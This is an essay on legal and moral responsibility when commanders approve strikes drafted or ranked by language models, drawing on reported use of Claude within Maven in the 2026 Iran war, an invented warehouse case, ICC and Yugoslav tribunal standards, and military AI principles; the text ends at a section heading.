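# Command responsibility when commanders act on language-model recommendations

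## How language-model advice reaches a commander, and what responsibility means

Command responsibility is a doctrine in the law of war that makes a military superior criminally liable if he knew or should have known of his subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Direct liability, by contrast, is criminal liability for one's own act, such as ordering or approving an unlawful attack. In everyday use, "command responsibility" often covers both, along with the looser idea that a commander answers for whatever his unit does.

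Commanders now sometimes act on advice from language models, AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in answer to a request. A model may summarise the intelligence, rank the targets or draft the recommendation, and an officer then approves the result. If the attack proves unlawful or mistaken, people disagree about who should answer for it. Some say the commander is fully responsible, whatever aid he used. Others say this would blame him for a process he hardly controlled. Some lawyers and scholars would also extend liability to others, such as the staff who passed the advice on or the company that supplied the model.

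### From intelligence to approval

The commander of a large formation works from what his staff have collected, sorted and written up, and rarely looks at raw intelligence. Much of this material comes as staff estimates, the written assessments his officers prepare to help him decide. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes the sequence for air strikes. A commander first asks for options in a given scenario. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets from satellite imagery, intercepted signals and other sources, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist known as a weaponeer matches targets to available munitions, and a lawyer tells the commander what the various strikes would entail. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and the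 operations staff turn the plan into orders for the units that carry it out.

The time available for review varies enormously. A deliberate target, which planners pick in advance, can sit on a list for years. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the list that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, maintains for possible wars. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and reviewers normally look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Moving or newly found targets leave less time for review. Albergotti reports that the military uses AI mostly to find targets of this kind, so there is usually less time to check what the AI finds.

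Software has been part of this chain for decades. An AI decision-support system is software that analyses information and offers assessments or recommendations, which a human may accept or reject. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, keep the term but warn that the word "support" can mislead, since such a system can also reduce the human's role.

Military staffs use language models for written work, which is much of what they produce. At US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, one tool gave the commander a summary of the previous 24 hours in about 15 seconds. An official told DefenseScoop that the same job used to take four or five people hours, as The Vanguard USA recounts in *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, but nobody outside the command has confirmed the saving. A source who had seen a demonstration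 by the software company Palantir told the BBC that officials frequently used the technology to compile one-page briefs for the chain of command, according to a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Models can also propose courses of action, rank targets by importance and draft the paragraph that justifies a strike.

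When a commander reads a one-page brief, the choice of which reports to mention and how firmly to state them has already been made. Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel of the US Army's 4th Infantry Division told Osborn (2026), in *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War*, that a commanding general on the division's new network gets "the rawest, most up-to-date data". That may be true of a map showing live positions, but it is not true of a summary.

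### Claude inside Maven

The best-known case is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to analyse drone video by machine. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. The current product, the Maven Smart System, shows intelligence from many sources on one map and lets a user pick a target, compare the aircraft or weapons that could hit it, and order the strike. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS.

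Anthropic's language model, Claude, reached the Pentagon's classified networks through Palantir, which announced the partnership in November 2024. Claude runs beneath Palantir software that lets users ask questions about documents they upload, set up assistants and build small tools. In a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, quoted by CSIS, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intent, develop courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed official at the agency estimated that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. These are insiders' estimates, and it is hard to know exactly what they measure.

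There is no serious doubt that US forces used Claude in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. In Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, discusses how long it would take to start moving off the Anthropic products the Pentagon was then using.

Claude's role is much less clear. The Washington Post, in a passage that the blogger Reece (2026) reproduces, cites two unnamed people for its account that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets, issued coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. CNN's Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, also relies on unnamed people for the claim that tools like Claude flagged potential targets for commanders. The BBC's sources list identifying potential targets among the tasks for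 Claude and other models. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes commanders using the combined system to list radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers and rank them.

Other writers describe a far smaller role for the model. Defense One, again following Joshi, argues that Claude helps the other modules work together and gives the operator a simpler way to use them, but does not itself recommend targets. Albergotti says it scans and summarises documents. In *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, an essay on the strike that hit a school in Minab on the first day of the war, Baker (2026) writes that language models "had nothing to do with the targeting".

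Part of this quarrel is about wording. "Maven, powered by Claude" is a bundle of software that includes computer-vision models that label objects in imagery and a separate algorithm that ranks weapons for a given strike. The Post's sentence could be accurate even if those components produced the nominations and Claude only answered questions about them. The claim has also become stronger in retelling. The Post's opening, as OODA Loop quotes it, describes Maven as "helping provide" targeting and prioritisation, while OODA Loop's own summary says the US used Maven with Claude to find and prioritise 1,000 targets in a day. Still, this reading does not account for the CNN and BBC reports, which say the model itself was used in finding targets. All of these sources are anonymous, and nobody has published an actual output. The evidence seems sufficient to conclude that Claude worked inside the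 targeting process, but not that it originated any particular nomination.

Whether the system summarizes reports or ranks options may matter less for responsibility than the dispute over it suggests, because a summary that leaves out one report can steer a decision as surely as a ranked list can. The Zambian Observer's *Targeting at “Machine Speed”* makes a bigger claim, that the system assesses the legal grounds for a strike before a human sees the option. If true, the system would also perform the lawyer's step, but the paper names no source for the claim.

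Claude's role has since ended, at least officially. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In early October 2026 the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, though people familiar with the matter said Claude had still been in use the week before. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* also reports the department's confirmation. The practice continues with other suppliers. The Pentagon has contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes an official who said Maven had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by September. The Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).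 RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom as also using AI in targeting work.

### What sets a language model apart

Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of an older decision aid, a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. It follows a fixed rule, so the same input always gives the same output, and anyone who doubts the answer can redo the calculation. Computer vision models already differ from this, because they learn statistical patterns from data and their workings are hard to trace. But their output is narrow. When a model draws a box around a shape and labels it a truck, an analyst can check the label by looking at the shape.

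An estimate drafted by a language model reads much like one from a competent captain, and its style is equally assured whether a sentence comes from an intelligence report or has no source.

A language model builds its answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text so far. It produces dates, place names and report numbers the same way, so a reference can look right but be wrong, or point to a document that does not exist. Connecting the model to a store of real documents helps, but it can still put the wrong date on a genuine report or cite a report for something the report does not contain.

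The same request can also produce different answers, because most systems choose among the likely continuations partly at random. A small change in the request's wording can change the answer too. A building might be a "probable depot" in one draft and a "possible depot" in the next. An officer who reads only one draft cannot see this variation.

The aircraft program also shows the working that produced its result. When a user asks a language model why it reached an assessment, it generates more text, which may or may not match the computation that led to the answer. People rationalise too, but a commander can cross-examine his intelligence officer, and after a few months he knows how far to trust him.

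### The warehouse

In an invented case that combines these features, a division commander has an hour to approve or reject 40 target nominations, or ninety seconds for each. One nomination is for a warehouse. A language model drafted the estimate, which lists the building as an ammunition depot, with three supporting intelligence reports and four expected civilian deaths. One of the reports is misdated. The commander approves the strike, and the building turns out to be a shelter.

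The pace is harsh but plausible. General Michael Kurilla, who ran Central Command until 2025, said the command had built a system that could handle over a thousand targets every 24 hours, or about 42 an hour (quoted in Lyngaas). That was the capacity of a whole theatre headquarters, not one officer's workload. The actual average was lower, at roughly 14 an hour, based on the 13,000 targets in 38 days that Stanley cited, according to Harper's report.

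Who is responsible in the warehouse case depends on details that remain open. The model may have introduced the wrong date, or the error may have been in the database for years. A staff officer may have opened the three reports before forwarding the estimate, or may have read only the draft. The correct date might have shown that the intelligence was stale, or it might have changed nothing.

### Five things people call responsibility

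A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for the lawful use of AI "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". This is less definite than it sounds, because "responsibility" has at least five meanings, which could easily lead to five different verdicts in the warehouse case.

Courts decide criminal liability, which applies to individuals. A prosecutor has to prove an unlawful act and mens rea, the state of mind that the crime requires, such as intent, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. A commander who honestly mistook the shelter for a depot may lack that state of mind. The charge against him would normally rest on direct liability, since he approved the attack himself. Command responsibility in the strict sense would require a subordinate to have committed a crime, for example by sending up the nomination despite knowing that families were sleeping in the warehouse.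 A language model cannot commit a crime, so its error alone does not make the doctrine apply.

Military discipline concerns whether someone did his job properly. A service can reprimand an officer, remove him from command or end his career for carelessness that falls well short of a war crime. The line between discipline and criminal law is blurred, because some armed forces can also try dereliction of duty before a court-martial. If the commander approved 40 nominations without opening any of them, the first consequences he faced would probably be disciplinary.

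Under state responsibility, a country answers to other states for what its armed forces do. If they break international law, it may owe an apology or compensation even if no individual is guilty. Iran made a claim of this kind at the UN Security Council in November 2026. Its envoy, quoted in Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026), argued that neither advanced technology nor the use of private companies could shield the United States or Israel from accountability. Because the envoy represents a party to the war and the outlet is Iranian, the article is evidence that Iran made the claim, not that the alleged violations occurred, but the legal point about private contractors does not depend on who makes it.

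Moral blame is what a person deserves, whatever a court or a superior decides. Philosophers usually tie it to knowledge (what the person knew or could have found out) and control (whether the person could really have acted otherwise). Having only ninety seconds per target therefore reduces a commander's blame, but it counts against him if he agreed to the schedule.

Finally, responsibility can mean the blame that observers assign. This is a fact about the observers, and researchers can measure it by describing a case to people and asking whom they blame and how much. It need not match what anyone deserves or what the law says. The public can blame software, for example, even though no court could convict it and no military service could demote it. Albergotti describes an "immediate rush to blame AI" after the Minab strike, while his own sources faulted the people who had compiled the target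 lists.

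## The view that the commander answers in full, whatever aid was used

Supporters of this view point out that commanders have always decided on information they did not gather and could not fully check, such as a scout's report, a map or an estimate from the intelligence section. Any of these can be wrong, but nobody thinks a wrong map makes the decision any less the commander's. On this view, a language model that drafts the estimate is another such source. It changes what the commander knows, or thinks he knows, but he still decides. Davit Khachatryan likewise writes that with decision-support software, "nothing happens until a commander or operator approves the recommendation".

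Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that updated the Geneva Conventions, also puts the duty to verify a target on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", wherever their information came from. The software cannot share the blame. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, agrees with the scholars who think courts could not punish an AI system, because it has no guilty mind and punishment would mean nothing to it.

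The best argument for this view is probably the one about incentives. If using an aid reduced the user's liability, an army could protect its officers by buying more software, and the main beneficiaries would be the officers who read the least.

Much of the legal writing concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. Heller (2023) argues that anyone who knowingly uses such a weapon to commit a war crime is directly responsible for it, just as if they had used a rifle. The argument should be easier to make for a decision aid, since a person approves each strike.

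### Direct liability

A commander rarely fires the weapon himself, so a prosecutor has to connect him to the strike. Article 25 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), offers two main ways to do so. If the pilots know that the target is unlawful and attack it on his orders, he is liable for ordering their crime. If they honestly believe they are bombing a depot, they commit no crime, but he may have committed one through them, because the article covers crimes committed through another person "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible".

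Some lawyers would apply the doctrine of perpetration through another person by treating the software as the "other person". Coco disagrees because the doctrine concerns people who are used like instruments, and an AI system is literally an instrument. He adds that this makes little difference, since the human user is a perpetrator either way.

The unlawful act is usually either intentionally directing an attack at civilians or civilian objects or, in a war between states, launching an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage.

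The mental element is harder to prove. Unless another rule applies, Article 30 of the Statute requires intent and knowledge. Under that article, a person intends a consequence, such as the death of civilians, if he means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". Awareness that it might occur is not enough. Coco reports that the ICC has generally required a high degree of certainty. Bo goes further in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025). Citing a 2008 ruling against two Congolese militia leaders, Bo says that war crimes in the conduct of hostilities require direct intent.

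Other courts have accepted a lesser degree of fault. Under Additional Protocol I, an attack on civilians is a grave breach, the treaty's term for its most serious violations, if the attacker acts "wilfully". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its commentary on the treaty, reads "wilfully" to include recklessness, where a person is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. The commentary excludes ordinary negligence, where a person acts without thinking about the consequences. According to Coco, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia followed this approach, for example in the cases of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps besieging Sarajevo, and Pavle Strugar, whose forces shelled the old town of Dubrovnik.

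These standards give different results in the warehouse case, where the supposed depot turns out to be a shelter.

| The commander's state of mind | ICC, under Article 30 | Yugoslav tribunal's approach |
|---|---|---|
| He wanted to hit the people sheltering there | Guilty | Guilty |
| He knew the building was only a shelter and approved the strike anyway | Very probably guilty | Guilty |
| He saw a real chance that it was a shelter and accepted the risk | Probably not guilty | Can be guilty |
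| The possibility never crossed his mind, though a careful officer would have seen it | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The entries are predictions. When Bo wrote in 2025, no court had yet tried anyone for a war crime committed with AI-enabled targeting.

The third row of the table implies, awkwardly, that a worse estimate from the model can give the commander a better defence. If the draft calls the building a "possible depot" and mentions families nearby, a commander who reads it and goes ahead has seen a risk and accepted it. If the model leaves out the doubt and writes "depot", the same commander may be honestly confident.

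Which court hears the case also matters. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the Rome Statute, so an officer from one of these countries is much more likely to face a court at home, if he faces one at all. The ICC can still try him in some cases, such as when the crime takes place on a member state's territory.

### Command responsibility from Yamashita to the Rome Statute

The second route concerns other people's crimes. Its modern history begins with the case of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War. His troops killed vast numbers of civilians and prisoners. Prosecutors charged him with failing to control his men, and did not have to prove that he had ordered the killings. His lawyers argued that the American advance had wrecked his communications. A US military commission in Manila sentenced him to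 death in December 1945, and the Supreme Court declined to stop the execution in February 1946. The majority held that a commander must take the measures within his power to control his troops, but left unclear how much he has to know about their crimes. Critics have since read the case as close to strict liability, which is guilt without proof of fault.

Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, makes superiors responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it. Article 87 sets out commanders' duties, which The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* summarises as making sure that their forces know the law, preventing breaches and punishing them where necessary. The United States has not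 ratified the Protocol, though it accepts many of its provisions.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, *Responsibility of commanders and other superiors*, governs command responsibility at the ICC. A prosecutor must prove all three of its main elements.

The first is effective control over the people who committed the crimes, which means the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes, or to hand the matter to the authorities. Rank alone does not prove it. A division commander has effective control over his own targeting staff, but probably not over an analyst at a national agency who entered the warehouse in a database years ago.

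The commander must also have known of the crimes or, "owing to the circumstances at the time", should have known. On the usual reading, "should have known" is broader than the Protocol's test, because it can cover a commander who received no warning but would have found out if he had been diligent. Some criminal lawyers object that this convicts a commander for negligence in connection with a crime that requires intent. Miller, a US Army lawyer, takes a demanding view of the duty in *Command Responsibility* (2021), arguing that a commander must seek out information reasonably available to him and may not rely on assurances from superiors or subordinates that he should have known to be unreliable. How much a commander should understand about his software's failings is unsettled. Coco describes a choice between requiring technical foresight and applying a more flexible test of reasonableness.

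Finally, the commander must have failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" within his power to prevent or repress the crimes or to report them for investigation. Preventing and punishing are separate duties, so a commander who first hears of a crime the next morning becomes liable if he then does nothing.

Lawyers disagree about whether causation is a further element. The article speaks of crimes committed "as a result of" the commander's failure to exercise proper control, and the Case Matrix Network's *International Criminal Law Guidelines* list causation separately. Coco calls the point controversial. If causation is required, a prosecutor would have to show that better supervision would have made a difference, which may be difficult when the underlying error was in a database that nobody on the staff could see.

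### What the Bemba appeal did to "necessary and reasonable measures"

In 2002 Jean-Pierre Bemba, the leader of a Congolese armed movement, sent troops into the Central African Republic, where they murdered, raped and pillaged. Trial judges at the International Criminal Court convicted him under Article 28 in March 2016. The court's appeals judges reversed the conviction by three votes to two in June 2018 (International Criminal Court, 2018).

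The majority rejected the finding that Bemba had failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures. In its view, the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was to investigate and discipline troops from a distance, in a foreign country. The majority also held that a commander need not take every conceivable measure and may weigh costs and benefits when choosing among them. The International Criminal Court's *Non-Authoritative Summary of Appeal Judgment* (2018) explains that the majority expected the trial judges' findings of fact to be "clear and unassailable".

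The facts left room for disagreement. According to the Case Matrix Network, judges at an earlier stage had noted that Bemba warned his troops of arrest and trial but that his movement suspended only two commanders. They had already limited the duty to measures within a commander's "material possibility", so the later dispute was largely about how to apply that limit. In an opinion that the International Criminal Court published with the judgment, the two dissenters disagreed with the majority about the measures and would have upheld the conviction.

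The ruling loosens the third element for a commander who relies on machine advice. If his targeting staff handle hundreds of nominations a night, he could argue that having a second officer reread every one would have stalled the operation, and that checking one in ten was a reasonable compromise. A court following the majority's approach would have to take this argument seriously. Still, three votes to two is a narrow basis for a general rule, and Bemba's difficulty was that he was far from his troops, which gives less of an excuse to a commander whose staff work in the next room.

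### Where the second route fits machine advice

Command responsibility does not directly cover a bad recommendation, because it requires a human subordinate who has committed a crime. If the model misdates a report and an honest staff officer passes it to an honest commander, no subordinate has committed a crime that the commander could answer for. Coco treats control over an algorithm as different in kind from control over people. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want judges to adapt the doctrine to decision-support systems, but that would change current law.

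The doctrine can apply when subordinates misuse the software. Suppose the division commander has delegated night-time approvals to six officers, who approve the model's nominations without opening the supporting reports. After two strikes hit family homes, one officer says openly that some of the remaining nominations are probably houses too, but the group carries on as before. A complaint reaches the commander, who likes the pace and does nothing. He has effective control of the officers and was warned, and he could have stopped the practice or had them investigated.

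Something like this may already have happened, with software that was not a language model. Bo quotes a report by +972 Magazine about Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as targets in Gaza. An anonymous source told the magazine that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, and that staff often served as a "rubber stamp". If this one person's account is accurate, senior officers almost certainly noticed the pace.

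Unread approvals alone are not enough to convict the commander, however. The prosecutor must also show that the six officers themselves committed a crime, which requires proving their mental state as well as the commander's. Under the Yugoslav tribunal's approach, officers who foresaw that they were bombing houses and accepted it could be guilty. Under Article 30, they probably would not be guilty unless they knew that a particular nomination was a house. If the officers were merely careless, they committed no war crime for which their commander could be held responsible.

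Oddly, this means that a commander who carelessly fails to notice his subordinates deliberately killing civilians can be convicted of a war crime under the "should have known" test, but a commander who carelessly approves a strike that kills the same number of people cannot. Bo expects prosecutions to shift towards failures of supervision as machines do more of the work, but as long as command responsibility depends on a subordinate's crime, those prosecutions will not cover a merely careless approval.

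### Honest and careless mistakes

The weakest part of this view is its premise that the aid changes only what the commander knows, because guilt for most war crimes depends on that knowledge. The commander is the right defendant because the decision was his, but he may have a complete defence. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the mental element of the crime. The mistake does not have to be reasonable, though judges are less likely to believe that a commander made a very unreasonable one.

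Heller gives several examples from war without AI. A soldier who fires on a vehicle he believes is an enemy tank commits no war crime if it turns out to be a Red Cross ambulance. A soldier also commits no war crime if he fires a missile at an ammunition depot believing that only a few civilians are there, and dozens more arrive while the missile is in flight. The warehouse commander is in much the same position. His estimate was four expected civilian deaths, and if he believed it, he did not know that the harm would be excessive.

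Heller uses these examples to defend autonomous weapons. In his view, an accountability gap counts against a new weapon only if it is larger than the gap that already exists with human soldiers. He also thinks experience narrows the gap, since an operator "could hardly plead ignorance" if he kept using a system he knew had behaved unpredictably. The same reasoning applies to language models. Once a headquarters has found several misdated reports in its drafts, a commander who still approves drafts unread is closer to recklessness than he was in the first week.

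How much closer this brings the commander to recklessness is debatable. All commanders know that some of their intelligence is wrong, and courts do not call them reckless whenever they act on it. Recklessness generally involves a substantial and unjustified risk that the person actually foresaw. A commander who knows that the model gets one date in fifty wrong does not necessarily suspect that this warehouse is a shelter. A prosecutor would need something to connect the two, such as a warning about this source or this type of building.

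Bo accepts that the gap predates AI but refuses to treat it as inevitable. She doubts that human and machine errors can be separated cleanly enough to compare, because people's decisions and the machine's output influence each other. She also cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how responsibility can disappear within an ordinary targeting process. The specialist who estimates casualties feels pressed to give a low figure, which the commander trusts. Everyone can then blame the deaths on flawed intelligence. On this account, such a "mistake" is often a failure of the whole process, and calling it a mistake helps to conceal that failure.

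Heller's comparison is the right one for the narrow question of whether AI makes things worse, but it should count the total number of mistakes as well as the rate. Suppose that one strike in a hundred hits civilians through an honest mistake, which is not a crime. If software lets a headquarters carry out 500 strikes in the time it once needed for 100, five strikes will hit civilians in that time instead of one, even though the software is no less accurate than the people were. Bo similarly warns that the speed and scale of AI-enabled targeting increase the potential for error.

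On the larger question of whether the commander answers in full, Bo has the stronger argument. The gap still exists even though it is old, and anyone who says the commander is fully responsible should admit that a criminal court will often acquit him.

### The reply from discipline and state responsibility

Supporters of the view can reply that criminal law is only one way to hold a commander responsible. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I refers to "penal or disciplinary responsibility". Disciplinary proceedings can punish carelessness that the law of war crimes does not cover, and under US military law even negligent dereliction of duty is an offence. On Miller's account, a commander does not control every engagement but is responsible for training his forces, setting limits on the use of force and investigating possible violations. A superior can judge him on all of these.

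The record of discipline is mixed. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. US investigators concluded that the personnel involved had not known it was a hospital, and the military did not treat the attack as a war crime. It took administrative or disciplinary action against about 16 people. After an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in August 2021, the Pentagon punished nobody. A military service can discipline its members for careless mistakes, but it decides whether to do so, and it may also have bought the software and set the pace of operations.

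State responsibility is the other part of the reply. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armed conflict, treats it as one of two central legal frameworks for keeping humans responsible for autonomous weapons, alongside individual criminal responsibility (SIPRI 2022). Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state at war is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. Coco, whose article covers only criminal law, notes that other branches of international law may be better suited to collective or systemic harm. Harm caused by a misdated report that passes through a database, a model and three officers seems to be of that kind.

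The injured side would still have to show that the attack broke the law. If the commander did everything feasible to verify the target and was deceived anyway, there may be no violation and no duty to pay. If he was careless, the state may have to pay, but the commander himself answers for it only if his superiors decide that he should.

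## What military AI principles say about human responsibility

Since 2020, the US Defense Department and several groups of states have published principles on the military use of AI, all of which keep responsibility with humans. Superiors need a standard for disciplining careless commanders, but much of the principles' wording comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. It is therefore not obvious what they require of a commander who reads an estimate drafted by a language model.

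### The Pentagon's principles and directive

In a February 2020 memorandum, the US Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The first requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care, while remaining responsible" for developing, deploying and using AI. The wording is broad enough to cover a language model that writes summaries. But "personnel" includes everyone from programmers to generals, and the principle does not divide responsibility among them.

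The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, reprints the principles and adds more specific duties. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must do so "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Designers must build the weapon so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive applies throughout the department, including to the combatant commanders who run headquarters such as Central Command.

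It is unclear whether the directive applies to decision aids. It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapons with software that points out potential targets to an operator or prioritizes selected targets, as long as the operator chooses what to attack. The Maven Smart System does much the same and can pass on the order to strike, so it could reasonably be considered part of a weapon system. A language model that only drafts the staff estimate probably falls outside the directive.

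Such software faces less scrutiny than most autonomous weapons, even if the directive covers it. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waives the review for urgent military need. Purely semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review, though they still need testing, legal review and trained operators. Software that helps a headquarters approve hundreds of strikes a day could therefore be fielded without the senior review that most new autonomous munitions need.

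Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for not clearing up ambiguities from the 2012 version, which already contained the phrase about appropriate human judgment. The vagueness is deliberate. The Canadian law professor Leah West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, quotes a 2018 US working paper arguing that no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. US officials also preferred "judgment" to "meaningful human control", the phrase many campaigners use, because an operator can have complete control of a weapon and still use it badly.

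Lawyers routinely work with words like "reasonable", which courts have partly defined by deciding cases in public. No court does the same for "appropriate" in the directive. The directive also sets no penalty of its own. An officer who ignored it might face a charge of dereliction of duty, but the prosecutor would first have to establish how much care was appropriate.

### The Political Declaration and "appropriate care"

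The United States used similar language in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It was unveiled in The Hague in February 2023, and 32 states had endorsed it by 1 November, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). West counted 54 endorsements in 2024.

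The declaration covers more than the directive. The copy archived as AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) includes "generating recommendations" and tasks that "remain purely in the digital realm" in its definition of AI, so a machine-drafted estimate clearly qualifies. It says states should train the people who "use or approve the use" of AI, which includes a commander who never uses the software. One aim of the training is to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

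But the declaration is not legally binding, and its duties fall on states. States "should" ensure that their personnel exercise appropriate care, but the declaration sets no penalty for those that fail to do so.

West wrote her paper to support a working group on accountability that Canada and Portugal led for the endorsing states. She points out that "appropriate care" is not a term in the law of war or in international criminal law, and derives a meaning for it from what "meaningful human control" and "human judgment" have in common. On her reading, commanders and operators must make a conscious decision about using the system in the particular context. They should base that decision on how the system works, their training, what they know about the target and its surroundings, and the law.

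West turns this into questions that a commander who relies on AI in targeting should be able to answer: how many people or objects of doubtful status are in the area, how well the system can tell civilian from military ones, how often the data are updated, and how the system weighs old information against new. The last two questions would have helped in the warehouse case, where one of the reports had the wrong date. West argues that the law forbids a commander to rely on the system if it makes these assessments worse than his own staff would in the same situation.

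Her reading is sensible and far more specific than the declaration itself, but she goes too far when she links it to criminal liability. Discussing autonomous weapons, she asks whether the commander reasonably understood the weapon, authorised it in keeping with its purpose and the law, and met his duties if something went wrong. She considers him liable if he failed on any of these points "and a war crime ensues". But most war crimes require more than carelessness. A commander who never asks how old the data are has not taken appropriate care, yet he may have committed no crime, so the standard fits military discipline better than criminal law.

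West accepts that an unforeseeable software error can leave no individual criminally liable. In that case, she relies on the responsibility of the state that chose to use the system.

### Policy words and their legal meanings

West also uses "command responsibility" more loosely than criminal lawyers usually do, applying it both to a commander's own acts, which she calls direct command responsibility, and to the acts of his subordinates. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, warns against this kind of loose usage. He writes that the law uses "commander" for someone who commands people. A commander's duties to instruct, prevent and punish depend on having subordinates who can understand an order and change their behaviour. In Kgomosotho's view, a person who operates a machine-learning system is not its commander and should answer for his own acts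 as an individual.

Kgomosotho writes about autonomous weapons, but the same confusion can arise with decision aids. If a policy makes the commander "responsible for the AI", a lawyer might treat the software as a subordinate under Article 28 of the Rome Statute. That case would fail because software cannot commit a crime. The lawyer would do better to charge the commander directly.

"Responsible command" can also be confused with command responsibility. West, drawing on the military lawyer Geoffrey Corn, uses the phrase for a commander's professional duty to train, organise and discipline his unit. The two are linked, but this duty is much wider. A colonel who never teaches his staff how the model fails may be doing his job badly, but he is not a war criminal unless one of them commits a crime and the other conditions are met.

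Kgomosotho also objects to "unintended engagements", the directive's term for force used against people or objects that the commander did not mean to target. The department aims to reduce their probability and consequences to "acceptable levels". He argues that most or all of them would be indiscriminate attacks, which the law bans outright. This seems too strong, because a commander who strikes a building he honestly takes for a depot has aimed at a specific target, even if he failed to take proper precautions. Still, Kgomosotho has a point that the language of error rates can make an unlawful attack sound like a technical fault.

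### The REAIM summits

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produced a third group of texts. According to Spain's Foreign Ministry, the Call to Action from the 2023 Hague summit urges states to give priority to responsible development and use. The ministry describes the Blueprint for Action, from the 2024 Seoul summit, as a set of principles on legal compliance, meaningful human control and accountability.

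The most detailed text on decision aids is Pathways to Action, produced at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain. In it, REAIM participants agreed that such systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The right degree of human involvement depends partly on training and fatigue, which matters for a commander near the end of a long list of nominations. States and individuals are to remain accountable for "both actions and omissions". For a commander who approves a strike without reading the evidence, the approval could count as an action and the failure to read as an omission. The text also recommends that operators and others in the chain of command have time to become familiar with a system before it is used in operations.

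The A Coruña declaration has less political support than the texts from the first two REAIM summits. More than 50 countries endorsed the first text and more than 60 the second, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) by RSIS, a research institute in Singapore. Of the 85 states that attended the third summit, 40 had endorsed the new text by late February. The list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Foreign Ministry, has since grown to 45, including Britain, France and Ukraine. The United States endorsed both earlier texts and China endorsed the first, but neither endorsed this one. Several people at the summit blamed strained relations between Washington and its European allies for some countries' reluctance to sign, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

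| Text | Who is responsible, and for what | Decision aids covered? | Binding? | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ethical principles (2020) | Department personnel, for developing, deploying and using AI | Yes | As department policy | None |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon, for using it with appropriate care | Only as part of a weapon system | Within the department | None |
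| Political Declaration (2023) | States, for ensuring that personnel take appropriate care | Yes | No | None |
| REAIM Pathways to Action (2026) | States and individuals, for decisions throughout a system's life | Yes, explicitly | No | None |

### The American position in 2026

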